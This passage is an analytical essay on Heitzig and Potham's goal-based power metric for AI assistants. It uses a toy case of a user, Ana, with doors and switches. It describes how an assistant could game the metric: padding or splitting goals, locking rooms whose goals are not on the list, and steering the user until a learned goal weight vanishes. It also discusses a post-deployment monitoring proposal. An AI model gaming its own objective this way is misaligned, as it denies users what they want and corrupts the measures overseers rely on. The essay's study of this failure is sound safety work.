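| 5 | 83% | 1.80 bits |
| 19 | 53% | 2.40 bits |
| 40 | 34% | 2.21 bits |
| 100 | 17% | 1.51 bits |

An upper limit on the menu is useful, given the long lists of health plans, but this one is surprisingly high. With 19 options, Ana gets something she didn't want nearly half the time, because ζ is set to 2. At that value, the best menu for anyone who chooses fairly reliably always gives her what she wants only slightly more than half the time. Raising ζ to 3 cuts the best menu to about ten options and raises Ana's success rate to about 70 per cent.

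The best menu size also depends heavily on β. It is about six options if β is 2 and about 54 if β is 4, so an assistant that overestimates how well Ana chooses will offer her far too many. If she never made mistakes, there would be no limit on the best menu size.

### Nineteen of what?

The formula limits how many options an assistant offers, regardless of their value. If the assistant starts with 40 options, it can raise the score by removing about half of them. Since all the goals count equally, removing the train raises the score as much as removing a raft.

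Heitzig and Potham state the general result that a person who can choose between k goals and reach any of them for certain has log₂ k bits of power. This ranks situations by the number of goals within reach, as the counting rule ranks sets by the number of options. The two rankings are similar because neutrality has much the same effect as Pattanaik and Xu's axiom that all one-option sets offer equal freedom.

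Goal-based power therefore excludes the useless switches only if the list of goals leaves them out. If every final state counts as a goal, Ana can reach 64 goals with the switches and five with the doors. The scores are then 6 bits and 2.3 bits, so the assistant locks the doors again.

In an appendix, Heitzig and Potham suggest making every state a goal, because a separate list of goals is open to mistakes and manipulation. Such a list may contain many versions of one goal and only one of another, or include some goals that are much broader than others. If the list follows automatically from the assistant's model of the world, nobody can slant it in these ways, but whoever designs the model still influences the list by deciding which details the model records. An earlier version of the work, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham,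 2025), had rejected single end states as goals, arguing that they were too specific and that the list would behave badly when someone refined the model. If the model starts recording whether a lamp is on, every room becomes two goals, much as listing carriages separately turned one train into eight options.

Heitzig and Potham don't want an assistant to maximise its score completely, because they expect the score to leave out some important aspects of power. They would have it choose at random, with better odds for actions that score higher. But this doesn't help much when the gap between scores is large. If each extra bit doubles the odds of a setting, and every final state counts as a goal, the assistant would still lock the doors about 93 per cent of the time. More random choices would lower that figure, but would also make the assistant less reliable when the score was right.

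### Gaming the list of goals

A goal raises the score if the person can reach it and leaves the score unchanged if she can't. An assistant that could edit the list would therefore have no reason to remove difficult goals, but it could raise the score by adding easy ones or splitting a goal it can already help with.

For instance, suppose the assistant can open either the kitchen door or the other three doors. If each room is one goal, opening the kitchen scores 0 bits and opening the other three scores about 1.6. But if the list splits the kitchen goal into ten, one for each kind of tea Ana could make there, opening the kitchen scores 3.3 bits, so the assistant would open it and leave the other three rooms closed.

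Heitzig and Potham warn that how the world model is trained, how detailed it is and which goals are chosen could all lead to "convenient" but inaccurate goal sets, and so to "wishful thinking". They call for independent researchers to try to break the approach. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also say that a system maximising goal-based power can game the choice of goals. They announce a companion manuscript on this failure and how to repair it, but it doesn't yet appear to be public.

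How easily an assistant could game the list depends on where the list comes from.

**A fixed list** of goals, finished before the assistant starts work, prevents the assistant from editing the goals. But the assistant loses nothing by blocking a goal that isn't on the list. If nobody thought to include visiting the library, it can keep the library locked. Heitzig and Potham hope to draw goals from what language models have learned about people in general, which would avoid collecting data on each person. That should cover common goals well, but a language model might produce dozens of versions of a popular goal and omit a rare one.

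**A learned list** changes as the assistant watches the person. Heitzig and Potham suggest weighting each goal by its estimated probability and updating the weights over time. This would solve the problem with the switches, because an assistant would soon learn that Ana never wants a particular arrangement of them. But the assistant also influences the behavior it learns from. Suppose it gives each of the four rooms a weight of a quarter and opens every door except the library's. The weighted sum is 0.75, so the score is about −0.4 bits. If Ana gives up on the library and the assistant concludes that she no longer wants it, the other three rooms share all the weight. The score then rises to 0 without the assistant opening another door, just as Bob's measured freedom recovered when he lost interest in medicine.

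**An externally set list** comes from people who don't benefit from a high score. They can include the library, treat all the kinds of tea as one goal and leave out the switches. They can also revise the list without basing the changes on the assistant's results. But they have to decide which goals a reasonable person might have, and people disagree about that.

Of these, an externally set list seems the best protection against padding, especially if its goals are broad and it is finished before training begins. Learned weights could then help the assistant serve a particular person, as long as no goal's weight could fall to zero just because she stopped pursuing it. But this gives up part of the approach's appeal, since Heitzig and Potham hope that an assistant can be both safe and useful without knowing what anyone wants. To keep the assistant from offering Ana switches instead of doors,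 someone has to know at least that she might want to be in a room and that nobody wants a particular arrangement of switches.

The same list could help people monitor an assistant after its release. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose checking records of its use for how often people achieve the goal they were pursuing and how many goals on the list a typical session satisfies, intended or not. With four goals on the list and one satisfied in each session, people would succeed 25 per cent of the time if their goals made no difference to what happened. A success rate of 90 per cent would show that their goals still had a large effect, and the rate would be zero if the doors were locked.

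They advise against training an assistant on the result, because "rewarding a system on its own measurement corrupts the measurement". Someone also has to record what each person was trying to do, which goal-based power was designed not to require.
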